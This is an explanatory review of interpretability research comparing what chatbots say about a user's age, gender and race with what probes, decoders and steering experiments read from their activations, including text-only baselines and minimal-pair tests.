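# What language models say about a user when asked, and what their internal states encode

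## The two measurements and the ways they can disagree

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot is a language model trained further to hold conversations. What people type into a chatbot gives clues to their age, gender, nationality and much else, and the answers they get often vary with those clues. Researchers use the term *user model* for whatever a language model represents internally about the person it is talking to. They can find out what a user model contains either by asking the chatbot about the user or by reading the numbers the model computes while it processes the conversation. These two measurements can disagree about the same conversation. For example, a chatbot may say it has no way of knowing the user's gender, while a simple classifier predicts it from those numbers alone.

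In a made-up conversation, a user opens with "Hello, I want to ask you some questions", then says "I am really into clothing design. Do you have any recommendations?", and talks about similar hobbies for a few more turns without mentioning gender. If the next message is "What is my gender?", the chatbot replies that it can't know that. If the next message is instead "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?", the chatbot recommends a dress. A classifier reading the network's internal numbers at the same point in the chat outputs "female".

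The example is a composite. Its opening turns follow the templates that *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used to build 14,000 synthetic conversations, and the wedding question comes from *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The example doesn't establish whether the user is a woman. *Reading Between the Prompts* includes a similar illustrative chat in which a man talks about clothing design and Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, infers that he is a woman.

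### How text becomes activations

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a plain account of how a language model produces text. The model splits the conversation into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (42 in Gemma 2 9B, 32 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B). In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "wedding" can take in information from "clothing design" several turns back. A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the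 model again.

The numbers computed at each layer are the model's *activations*. The next token depends only on the last vector in the stack, so anything about the user that affects that token has to reach that vector. If the chatbot recommends a dress because of the discussion of clothing design, the activations carried that connection, but not necessarily as a separate representation of gender.

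### What a probe measures

A *probe* is a separate, simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict an attribute from activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the standard recipe. The researcher collects texts with known labels, runs the model over each one, saves the activations at a chosen layer, and fits the classifier to predict the labels. Conversations held back from the fitting then serve to score it. The language model itself does not change. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, who trained the first probes for a chatbot's user model, used the logistic form:

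p(female) = σ(θ · x), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the vector of activations and θ is a list of weights of the same length. The product θ · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and σ converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Fitting the probe means finding the weights that make these probabilities best match the labels.

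Where the researcher reads the activations also matters. Chen and colleagues appended "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and read the activations at the end of that phrase, as did Neplenbroek and colleagues. Such a probe picks up what the model computes when the next word should be a gender. The activations might differ in the middle of an answer about recipes.

Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. A probe's only input is the network's activations, but these are computed from the conversation and cannot contain more information about the user than its text does. A probe may therefore succeed simply because the wording reveals the answer. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict. For conversations, the relevant baseline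 is the *text-only floor*, the accuracy that a simple classifier reaches from the wording alone. If a probe scored 95% and a word-counting classifier scored 94%, we would learn very little about the model from the probe.

The *decoder* is a more flexible instrument, a language model trained to answer, in words, questions about another model's activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the task. Choi and colleagues start their decoder as a copy of the model under study, feed it activations in place of a row of dummy tokens, and ask it what the model thinks the user's nationality is. The *decoded attribute* is whatever a probe or decoder reads from the activations.

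### What a question measures

A *direct question* asks the model to state an attribute of the user, and the model's *stated belief* is the value it gives in reply. The stated belief is specific to the wording of the question. "What is my gender?" asks for a fact, whereas "What gender do you think I am?" asks for a guess, and a person could consistently answer "I don't know" to the first and "a woman, probably" to the second. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked for the fact, while Choi and colleagues asked for the guess and, in a second version, added a list of options to choose from.

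Researchers can give human subjects a reason to answer honestly, for instance by offering bets or rewarding accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that these methods do not carry over to a language model, which cannot receive the money and may have no use for it. When asked a direct question, a model gives the reply that its training has made likely. Part of that training consists of people rating answers, which might favour refusals. The reply is one more output of the network and has no special standing as a report on the rest of it.

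An *indirect question* is a request that doesn't name the attribute but whose good answer depends on it, such as what to wear to a wedding. The attribute that the model's answers assume is its *revealed belief*. To measure it, Choi and colleagues append follow-up requests to a conversation, sample the model's answers, have a second language model judge which attribute, if any, each answer assumed, and average the judgments. Their procedure resembles the way decision theorists have long inferred people's beliefs from their choices.

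One weakness of this procedure is that the request can introduce the attribute it is meant to detect. Using real conversations from the PRISM dataset, Choi and colleagues found that when they asked Llama 3.1 for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. An indirect question can also fail to reveal the attribute. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked what to wear to a black-tie wedding, all three of their models gave one set of recommendations "for men" and another "for women". The dress in the opening example is therefore one of several possible answers.

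The word "belief" is only a label here. Herrmann and Levinstein would count an internal state as belief-like to the degree that it meets requirements of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. One can compare the two measurements without settling whether any state meets these requirements.

### Four quantities, six possible disagreements

The *ground truth* is distinct from the stated belief, the decoded attribute and the revealed belief. It is the user's actual attribute, as the user reports it or the dataset assigns it. A synthetic conversation has no user, so its ground truth is the label in the script.

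Any two of these four can disagree. Most of the examples in the table come from the two studies behind the opening example. The age example comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), in which six models had to match a text to one of three writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The writer in that study is a third party rather than the user, so the example is only an analogue.

| Quantities that differ | Observed case | Source |
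|---|---|---|
| Ground truth and stated belief | GPT-4o picks the right writer for a 17-year-old's text in 8 of 42 trials | *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* |
| Ground truth and decoded attribute | A synthetic user states a gender, then discusses hobbies stereotypical of another; probes on Llama 3.1 8B sometimes read the wrong one | Neplenbroek and colleagues |
| Ground truth and revealed belief | Llama 3.1 makes nearly every PRISM user the heroine of a story, men included | Choi and colleagues |
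| Stated belief and decoded attribute | After stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma 2 9B almost never names a race if asked, while the probe nearly always reads "Asian" | Neplenbroek and colleagues |
| Stated belief and revealed belief | After similar topics Llama 3.1 8B almost never names a race either, yet sets a story about the user's culture among Korean street food and K-pop | Neplenbroek and colleagues |
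| Decoded attribute and revealed belief | Researchers alter the activations of Llama 3.1 8B; a decoder that reads a single layer reports the new attribute, and the model's answers keep to the old one | Choi and colleagues |

Accuracy against the ground truth is separate from the gap between what a model answers and what its activations encode, and both measurements can be inaccurate at once. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes on a Gemma model mostly scored below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 when predicting the demographics of users in the Community Alignment Dataset. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, was asked to name the users' attributes directly, and for most attributes it did no better than always guessing the most common group. Low scores like these give no reason to think that either model withheld information about the users.

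### Declining, denying and getting it wrong

The gap takes different forms depending on whether a chatbot *declines* to guess the user's gender or *denies* having any information about it. A denial can be false, but a reply such as "I'd rather not guess" makes no claim about what the model has inferred, so no reading of the activations can show it to be false.

Real replies can be hard to classify as declining or denying. In the typical non-answer that Neplenbroek and colleagues report, the model says it has no access to "personal data" beyond what the user has told it. That may well be true if "personal data" means something like an account profile, but if it means any basis for a guess, a probe reading of "female" is evidence against it. The study searched answers for keywords and put all those that named no group, including refusals and clarifying questions, into one class, so its figures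 for unanswered questions don't separate declining from denying.

A chatbot can also state a wrong value. The two measurements disagree only if the activations encode a different value from the stated one. If a model encodes "woman" and answers "woman" when the user is a man, the answer is wrong but the measurements agree. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* contains many wrong answers, but it studies only behaviour, so it can't show whether those answers match what the activations encode.

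### Extractable, represented, used

How much a probe reading counts against a model's denial depends on what the reading establishes. The weakest claim is that the information is extractable, meaning that some classifier can recover the attribute from the activations. Belinkov stresses that a good probe score shows only this, because the researcher trains the probe separately from the model, and the model may not use what the probe finds.

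A stronger claim is that the model represents the attribute as a fact about the user. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) describe a probe for socioeconomic status that labels a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy. The probe could be detecting a property of the user or only of the word "Rolls-Royce". To find out which, they compared users who have a car of a given brand with users who heard from George that his friend has one, for brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce. A probe that tracks the user should respond to the brand in the first case and much less in the second. They also tried "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car", where a father's wealth is some evidence of his child's. They interpret the results as evidence for a user model.

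Another test is whether a probe transfers between kinds of evidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on prompts that state demographics explicitly and found that, in four open models, the same probes also predict demographics from names and occupations. A probe that had learned only the vocabulary of explicit statements would have had little basis for those predictions.

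The strongest of these claims is that the model uses the information. The usual test is *steering*, which means changing activations during a run to see whether the output changes. If a researcher pushes the activations from "female" towards "male" and the wedding advice moves from dresses to suits, the altered activations influenced the advice.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) defines activations as representing a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information for its task, and if they could in principle get the property wrong. The last condition is meant to explain failures, such as giving dress advice to a man. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops that condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. This dispute matters little for user models,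 since misreadings of the user are easy to find. It is harder to establish that the system uses the information, and an experiment that only trains probes does not test this.

### The 2023 proposal

The interest in user models goes back to *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), an essay on interface design. It starts from the observation that Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they address. In one dialogue, ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user, even while helping to pick clothes for a formal event, and switched to feminine forms once the user mentioned a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg concede that word statistics alone could produce the switch, but they guess that ChatGPT had an internal feature for the user's gender in every language, and that Portuguese grammar merely made it visible.

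They proposed that chatbots should have a dashboard showing, in real time, the system's model of the user and its model of itself. A 53-year-old in London would then notice if the chatbot's fashion advice was meant for a teenager in Cleveland. They called the argument "tentative and untested" and had no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. They also said that a much simpler method, "just asking a chatbot the right questions", might reveal something useful.

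Chen and colleagues, who include both essayists, built the dashboard a year later. They already doubted the value of asking chatbots directly, writing that chatbots give spurious accounts of their own reasoning or avoid the question. Their probes covered four attributes of the user. By September 2026, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) had fitted probes for thirteen attributes on three small open models.

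## What probes read about age and gender, and what the wording alone gives away

In 2024, Chen and colleagues probed Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Probes need thousands of labelled conversations, and real chats rarely come with the user's age attached, so they had two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself, play the users. They told the model what kind of user to play, such as "adolescent" or "female", and used that description as the label. They collected between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute, covering four age groups, two genders, and three levels each of education and socioeconomic status.

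They trained two kinds of probe on these conversations. The *reading probes* use the activations after the appended words "I think the gender of this user is", or the same words for another attribute. On conversations held back from training, they were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. The *control probes* use the activations at the end of the user's message, with nothing appended, and scored two or three points lower.

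Researchers have a practical reason for appending such words. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that a model's inferences about the user are hard to find because they do not sit at any fixed token. In that study's test, the user mentions one fact about themselves and asks for the infobox of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The researchers write the opening of the box, and the model has to fill in the line for gender. Both methods work by making the model answer. The control probes are closer to what the activations hold in ordinary conversation, and they get gender wrong about one time in eleven.

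### Steering the user model

Chen and colleagues then used the control probes to change the chatbot's behaviour. A probe's weights θ define a direction in the space of activations. Adding α times θ to the activations x raises the probe's total by a fixed amount, whatever the conversation is about:

θ · (x + αθ) = θ · x + α(θ · θ)

For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. Llama-2-Chat gave different advice when they pushed its activations towards different values of the attribute.

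A year later, Chen, Wu and colleagues extended the work to several open-weight chatbots in *What Kind of User Are You?* and framed it as a causal mediation analysis, in which cues in the conversation change the activations and the activations change the answer. They measured the two steps separately. For the first, they probed the activations, and also deleted single words from the user's messages to see how far each deletion moved the probe's output. For the second, they steered the chatbots on 120 requests. Steering had the same effect on the answers as stating the user's attribute in the prompt. When they gradually raised the reading for socioeconomic status, the chatbots suggested increasingly expensive items.

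In the same analysis, probes trained only on synthetic chats predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy. That is a good score, but how much it means depends on what share of the commenters were men and how well a simple text classifier would do on the same comments. The poster that reports the result gives neither figure.

Users' demographics have proved much harder to infer from real conversations with chatbots. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had to sort users into two equally large groups, such as men and women. The best probes scored about 0.7, where guessing would score about 0.5. The researchers trained and tested the probes on different participants, so the probes could not succeed by recognising a person's habits. The scores were probably low partly because people often tell a chatbot little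 about themselves. In one of the two datasets, three quarters of the conversations began from an assigned prompt, such as a request for popular cafes in Pondicherry. Text from a model told to write like a woman contains many more clues.

### How well a word-counting classifier does

Garg objected in October 2026 that the probes might score well only because the role-played user's wording gives the attribute away. To measure how much the wording reveals, Garg trained a classifier on the text of the same conversations. It involves no language model and uses only single words, pairs of adjacent words, and sequences of two to four letters, each weighted by how often it appears in the conversation and how rare it is elsewhere.

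Garg reads every probe score against two reference points. Let T be the attribute, I the full input that the model received, and O a restricted description of that input, in this case the counts of words and letter sequences. The *floor* is the share of the variation in T that the best possible prediction from O can explain, and the *ceiling* is the same share for the best possible prediction from I:

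floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

No probe can beat the ceiling, since the model computes its activations from I. The distance between floor and ceiling is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with U = 0 does no better than the surface description, and a probe with U = 1 extracts everything the input contains. For categorical attributes, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variation. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because the best possible prediction from a whole conversation cannot be estimated well. With these choices, the floor is the text-only floor, which the table lists beside the scores that Chen and colleagues published in 2024.

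| Attribute | Guessing the commonest class | Text-only floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Share of headroom, reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

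Every reading probe's score falls within the word counter's interval, and every control probe scores below the word counter. Gender is the probes' best case. The reading probe scores 0.94 and the word counter 0.92, so the probe recovers 0.02 of the remaining 0.08, or a quarter (Garg's 0.27 comes from the unrounded scores). But the word counter's score is itself an estimate. If its true value were 0.89, the bottom of the interval, the probe would have recovered 0.05 of 0.11, or 45%. If it were 0.94, the probe would have recovered nothing. With so little headroom, small changes in the word counter's score change the share a lot, and Garg prefers to compare the raw accuracies, which are about the same.

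A classifier that sees only the user's turns does as well as one that sees the whole conversation, so the clues are in what the role-played user writes. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, its score fell to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender. Garg concludes that part of the clue is the style of the model that wrote the script. The gender scores don't really support this, because a classifier both trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations gets 0.77, which is almost the same. Llama-2-Chat seems to have written men and women who are harder to tell apart.

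This makes the Llama-2-Chat conversations the more interesting part of the data. Their gender floor of 0.77 leaves 0.23 of headroom, enough to show whether a probe adds information beyond the text. The published accuracy of 0.94 pools conversations from both sources, so it doesn't show how well the probe did on these. Splitting the score by source would be an easy way to learn more from the 2024 data.

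Probes for other properties have passed this kind of test. Garg computed a floor for earlier work in which probes read the location of named places from Llama 2 models. The spelling of a place's name explains 61% of the variation in its coordinates worldwide, and the probes explain 88% to 91%, which covers most of the rest. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tests whether activations show that a conversation has high stakes for the user. It includes a baseline, a word-statistics classifier trained on the study's synthetic data, which did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. The probes for user attributes would also have passed a floor test if the role-played users had been less obvious.

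The people who made these conversations wanted them to reveal the attribute, so any method could achieve high accuracy. In Garg's view, that accuracy can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. A model that represented its user very well would have produced the same scores as one that didn't represent its user at all. Garg adds that a real test would need data in which the wording does not cue the attribute. The text must still contain some evidence about the user, or the model would have nothing to go on, so the useful cases are those with evidence that takes knowledge of the world to interpret.

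### Why the floor does not dispose of steering

The floor doesn't bear on steering, because a word-counting classifier has no activations and so can't explain why changing a model's activations changes its advice. Garg accepts this and presents the method as a complement to interventions, used to establish how much a probe score can show before anyone intervenes. The control probes, which supplied the steering directions, read the attributes less accurately than the word counter did, but this matters little for steering because a direction can be a mediocre classifier and still strongly influence the output.

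The direction θ is harder to interpret. It might represent only the kind of talk that a model produces when it plays a woman, with typical hobbies and turns of phrase, and not the user's gender. Pushing the activations along θ would then make the chatbot answer as though the conversation had contained more such talk, and its advice would change in the same way. The 2025 finding that steering has the same effect as plainly stating the attribute counts against this explanation, because a plain statement mentions none of the hobbies. But the finding doesn't rule it out, since the word "woman" can also activate associations with the hobbies and phrases that usually appear near it in text.

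The mediation analysis shows that the activations differ between kinds of user and that pushing them changes the answer. A single test combining these steps would show more convincingly whether the activations shape the answer when nobody intervenes. One could leave the clues in the conversation, hold the activations constant along θ, and check whether the advice is still gendered. Chen and colleagues call the analysis "delicate" because the cues are subtle and other variables interfere.

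Evidence from real chats suggests that demographics have little effect on advice. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* took conversations from the PRISM dataset, appended questions about what salary to ask for, and compared the answers that pairs of users would get from Gemma 3 12B. When two users had discussed the same topic, their recommended salaries differed by $1,494 on average if they belonged to the same demographic group and by $1,508 if they did not. When they had discussed different topics, the figures were $1,678 and $1,681. Discussing different topics therefore widened the average gap by more than $170, while belonging to different groups widened it by at most $14. Conversations about luxury travel tended to raise the recommended salary, and conversations about job search tended to lower it.

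This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain differences in advice by a user model. But it doesn't show that the models lack a user model, because the comparison sorts users by the group they actually belong to. If Gemma often inferred a user's gender incorrectly and based its answer on that inference, men and women would get nearly the same salary figures on average, even though the errors affected individual answers. Detecting this would require sorting the conversations by the gender that the activations encode.

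### Training on statements and testing on occupations

Another reply to Garg is to train a probe on one kind of evidence and test it on another. In Garg's reanalysis of earlier probes for truth, for example, a text classifier trained on true and false comparisons of numbers is no better than chance (0.49) at judging whether a Spanish word is paired with its correct English translation. The published probes, trained on the same comparisons, judge the translations with 97% accuracy.

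Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built their December 2025 study of user attributes this way. They used four open models: Magistral 24B from the French company Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and OLMo2 1B, a small model from an American non-profit. They trained their probes on 2,500 short messages in which a user states gender, race and class outright, and 500 ordinary questions that disclose nothing. The disclosing messages also mention another person with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that a probe has to learn which attributes belong to the user.

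The probes did almost perfectly on messages of this kind. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report the AUC, which for gender is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen message from a woman than to one from a man. Averaged over the attributes, it was at least 0.99 on the three larger models and 0.92 on OLMo. These numbers are not evidence of inference, because the answer is in the text.

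The informative results come from messages that only give a name or a job. The gender probe on Magistral reached an AUC of 0.989 on first names common among American men or women. For occupations, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 50 jobs from US labour statistics and wrote 25 messages for each, in which the user mentions the job and nothing else about themselves. They then compared the probes' readings with the actual workforce using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

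| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The results are strong for gender but uneven for class. A probe trained only to recognise "I'm a woman" in the activations ranks occupations in roughly the same order as labour statistics do, with nannies towards one end and carpenters towards the other.

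Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not compute a text-only baseline for any of these results. Their robustness checks cover later turns of a conversation, attributes that the user implies by writing "as a husband", and messages in which another person's attributes could mislead the probe. A classifier that counts words, trained on the disclosing messages, would probably score close to chance on occupations, because words like "carpenter" did not appear with a label in its training data. The result for names is harder to predict. A quarter of the training messages were translations into ten other languages, including Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, where a woman who calls herself rich uses a word ending in "a". A classifier that counts letter sequences could learn that ending and apply it to "Maria". Running the comparison would take little work and would show how much of the 0.989 comes from spelling.

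Probes also detect the gender of names much less accurately in other conditions. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines messages to Llama 3.2 3B, varying whether the wording is typical of men or women and whether the name at the end is a man's or a woman's. A probe identified the type of wording with 98.8% accuracy but the gender of the name with only 71.7%. Some difference is expected, because gendered wording runs through the whole message while a name takes up only a token or two. Still, a user's name is much better evidence of gender than their style, so a probe reading a well-formed user model should have identified the name's gender easily.

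### A belief about the user or an association between words

Even a perfect transfer result would not show what the probe detects when a user mentions working as a nanny. The model might represent the user as probably female. Or the word "nanny" might produce some of the same activations as "woman", because the two words often occur together in text, and it would do so no matter who the nanny was. In both cases, the probe's gender readings for different occupations would correlate with workforce statistics.

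The training data shows where the order comes from, but we can't use it to distinguish the belief from the association, since both would have to come from such text. OLMo is the only one of the four models whose training text is public. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled passages mentioning people in various occupations from this text and had GPT-5 label each person's gender. The share of women in an occupation's passages had a correlation of 0.795 with the gender that the probe reads from the model. For sports, the correlation was 0.776.

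Some evidence suggests that the probes read word associations rather than beliefs about the user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared their probes with a survey by Kozlowski and colleagues, in which 398 Americans placed 59 items such as steak, opera and minivans on scales of gender, race and class. Where the survey showed a clear difference between two items, the GPT-OSS probes put them in the same order about 80% of the time for gender and race and 68% for class. But Kozlowski and colleagues had already found these cultural scales in word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers computed from which words occur near each other. Embeddings contain no information about a chatbot's user. If they place steak on the male side, finding the same association in a chatbot's activations is weak evidence that the chatbot represents a user who mentions steak as male.

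The tests with other people in the message are evidence against this. In one, the user is six months pregnant and says that a poor Black man gave up his seat for her. The only explicit gender word refers to the man. A probe that registered only gendered words would probably get the user's gender wrong, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that accuracy stayed high on such messages. So the probes do track whose attribute it is when someone's gender or class is stated or plainly implied. The messages about occupations, however, are all in the first person. None has a user say, for example, "my neighbour works as a nanny". If the reading moved as far for the neighbour's job as for the user's own, the probe would be picking up the word.

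Steering leaves the same doubt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked the models to guess whether the user's first name was Luna or Max, and pushed the activations along the gender direction in steps, with 100 repetitions at each step. As they increased the push, the guesses moved from one name to the other. They got similar results for race, asking whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, and for class, asking whether the user lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx. These questions suit the purpose better than questions about clothes because the answer is itself a claim about the user. But a push that made all female-associated words more likely would also produce "Luna". Asking for the neighbour's name under the same push would help check for this too.

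On balance, the transfer results make the user model more plausible than the 2024 accuracies did. They show that the models connect jobs and names with gender along the same direction that encodes what users state about themselves. It is still unclear whether the models attribute a gender inferred from a job title alone to the user in particular.

### A neutral message that reads as male

All of these results use a probe's output as a ranking or as a choice between classes. The output should not also be read as the model's confidence. An output of 0.94 for "male" does not mean that the chatbot is 94% sure it is talking to a man, and an experiment from August 2026 shows why. It used minimal pairs, two versions of a message that differ in a single feature, and recorded how far the difference moved the probes' outputs. The model was Llama 3.2 3B, the probes followed the 2024 design, and the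 520 pairs came from 48 neutral messages about travel, cooking, money and similar subjects.

The gender probe gives a neutral question a score of 0.94 for male. The score rises to 0.996 if the user writes "as a dad of three" and falls to 0.50, midway between male and female, if the user writes "as a mum of three".

The totals from which the probe computes its probabilities explain the puzzle. The total is about 2.75 for the neutral message, 5.5 for the dad's message and 0 for the mum's, so "dad" raises it by about 2.75 and "mum" lowers it by the same amount. "Mum" affects the model's internal state as strongly as "dad" does, but the neutral message is already so far on the male side that "mum" only brings the reading back to the middle.

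The starting point may arise because Llama treats users as male until the text indicates otherwise. It may also be an error in the probe, whose dividing line comes from long role-played conversations full of clues and may be in the wrong place for a single short question. The 0.94 figure is compatible with both explanations. The male starting point is surprising given that a related model, Llama 3.1, made nearly every PRISM user a woman when Choi and colleagues asked it for a story.

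The change in a reading between two versions of a message is more trustworthy than the reading itself. Adding one emoji moved the gender total by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. For the neutral message above, that would lower the reading only from 0.94 to 0.89. In 15% of the relevant messages, the emoji changed the prediction, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the reading for education, while changing American to British spelling had almost no effect on the reading for any attribute. The pattern was similar in three larger models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, although the sizes of the effects varied. Results for single phrases are less reliable. "My husband and I" had a slightly more male reading than "my wife and I", but the difference is too small to support a conclusion.

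The experiment also includes one case of the combined test that the mediation analysis lacks. A user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the message reads as male at 0.88. With an emoji added at the end, it reads as female at 0.90, and the answer focuses more on anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter keeps the emoji but steers the activations back towards male, the reassuring tone disappears. This is only one example, and the steering pushes the male reading to 0.998, well above the original 0.88, so it may do more than cancel the emoji's effect.

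The male starting point can create an apparent gap between what a chatbot answers and what its activations encode. Suppose a user asks a neutral question about cooking and then "What is my gender?", and the chatbot replies that it can't tell. A probe reading of 0.94 male would seem to contradict the reply, but the reply is correct because the conversation contains no evidence about the user's gender.

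## Experiments that ask the model and read its internals on the same conversations

To find out whether a model's answer differs from what its activations encode, researchers must measure both at the same point in the same conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues did this with three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They wrote the user's turns from templates, so they knew exactly which clues each model had received.

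Each conversation starts with an introduction, followed by six rounds in which the user mentions a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait and asks for advice. The researchers collected 404 items, mostly from social-science articles, that are associated with particular groups, such as miso soup with Asian people and beer with men. They also chose six neutral items, including bread, water and watching movies. The study covers four age groups, three genders, four races and two levels of socioeconomic status. It includes 250 conversations for each combination of introduction and topics.

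| The user's introduction | Topics of the six rounds | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions no group | Neutral | 250 |
| Mentions no group | Stereotypical of one group | 3,000 |
| States a group | Neutral | 3,250 |
| States a group | Stereotypical of a different group | 7,500 |

The researchers took four measurements after the introduction and again after one, three and six rounds. They removed each question from the conversation afterwards, so it could not affect the next round.

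The first measurement is a probe trained only on introductions. Some state a group ("Hello, I'm a teen girl"), and others are plain greetings, which form a separate "no information" class. The probe reached 100% accuracy on introductions, where the answer is in the text. Its training data never paired miso soup with a label, so a word counter trained on the same introductions couldn't have learned that link either. The text-only floor is therefore much less of a worry here than with role-played users.

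The second measurement is *surprisal*, which is large for a word that the model considers unlikely and small for one that it expects:

surprisal(w) = −log P(w | conversation, "I think the race of this user is")

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Neplenbroek and colleagues count how often each group's name has the lowest surprisal. Their method has no option for "no information", so it always counts some group, even if the model gives every name a low probability.

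They class surprisal with the measures of internals, but it comes from the model's output probabilities. If "Asian" has the lowest surprisal, the model is more likely to complete the sentence with "Asian" than with any other race. An attribute that shows up in surprisal can therefore affect the model's wording, at least when it has to complete a sentence about the user.

The other two measurements use direct and indirect questions. Each attribute has one direct question, such as "What is my race?", and five indirect ones, such as a request for authors from the user's ethnic background. An answer counts for a group only if it names that group and no other.

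### Stereotyped topics without disclosure

When users discussed topics stereotypical of a group but mentioned no group, no model named that group in more than 2.4% of its direct answers, and Gemma never did. The other measures changed a great deal. The table gives the percentage of conversations or answers that pointed to the group after six rounds, first with neutral topics and then with stereotypical ones.

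| Model and group | Probe | Lowest surprisal | Direct question | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Asian | 7.4 → 98.8 | 0.8 → 98.4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.2 |
| Gemma, Hispanic | 0 → 89.0 | 0 → 80.4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1.1 |
| Gemma, female | 35.6 → 92.6 | 76.4 → 99.2 | 0 → 0 | 20.4 → 40.2 |
| Llama, Asian | 0 → 24.6 | 0 → 0.8 | 0 → 0 | 2.1 → 25.8 |
| Llama, Hispanic | 0 → 53.8 | 0.4 → 74.8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 34.3 |
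| Llama, female | 0.1 → 20.0 | 100 → 99.6 | 0 → 0 | 18.2 → 20.9 |
| OLMo, Asian | 0 → 0 | 4.8 → 11.6 | 0 → 0 | 2.9 → 4.5 |
| OLMo, Hispanic | 0 → 5.4 | 0 → 0.8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.6 |
| OLMo, female | 0 → 0 | 16.4 → 74.4 | 0 → 0 | 9.0 → 15.0 |

The largest change in a probe reading is Gemma's for "Asian", from 7.4% to 98.8%, but this isn't the most convincing case. Gemma's answers to indirect questions almost never name Asian people either, so there is little sign that the encoded attribute affects what Gemma writes. The keyword search does miss some signs, because Gemma sometimes sets a story at a Lunar New Year festival without naming a group.

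Llama's results for Hispanic topics are better evidence of a gap, because the activations and the advice both change but the direct answers don't show it. With neutral topics, all four measures are at or near zero. With stereotyped topics, the probe's output is "Hispanic" in 54% of cases and a third of the indirect answers name Hispanic people, but none of the direct answers do.

The probe and surprisal often disagree, so the conclusion about each model depends on the measure. After stereotypically female topics, OLMo's probe never predicts "female", although "female" has the lowest surprisal in 74% of conversations. After Asian topics, Llama's probe predicts "Asian" in a quarter of cases, while "Asian" has the lowest surprisal in fewer than 1%.

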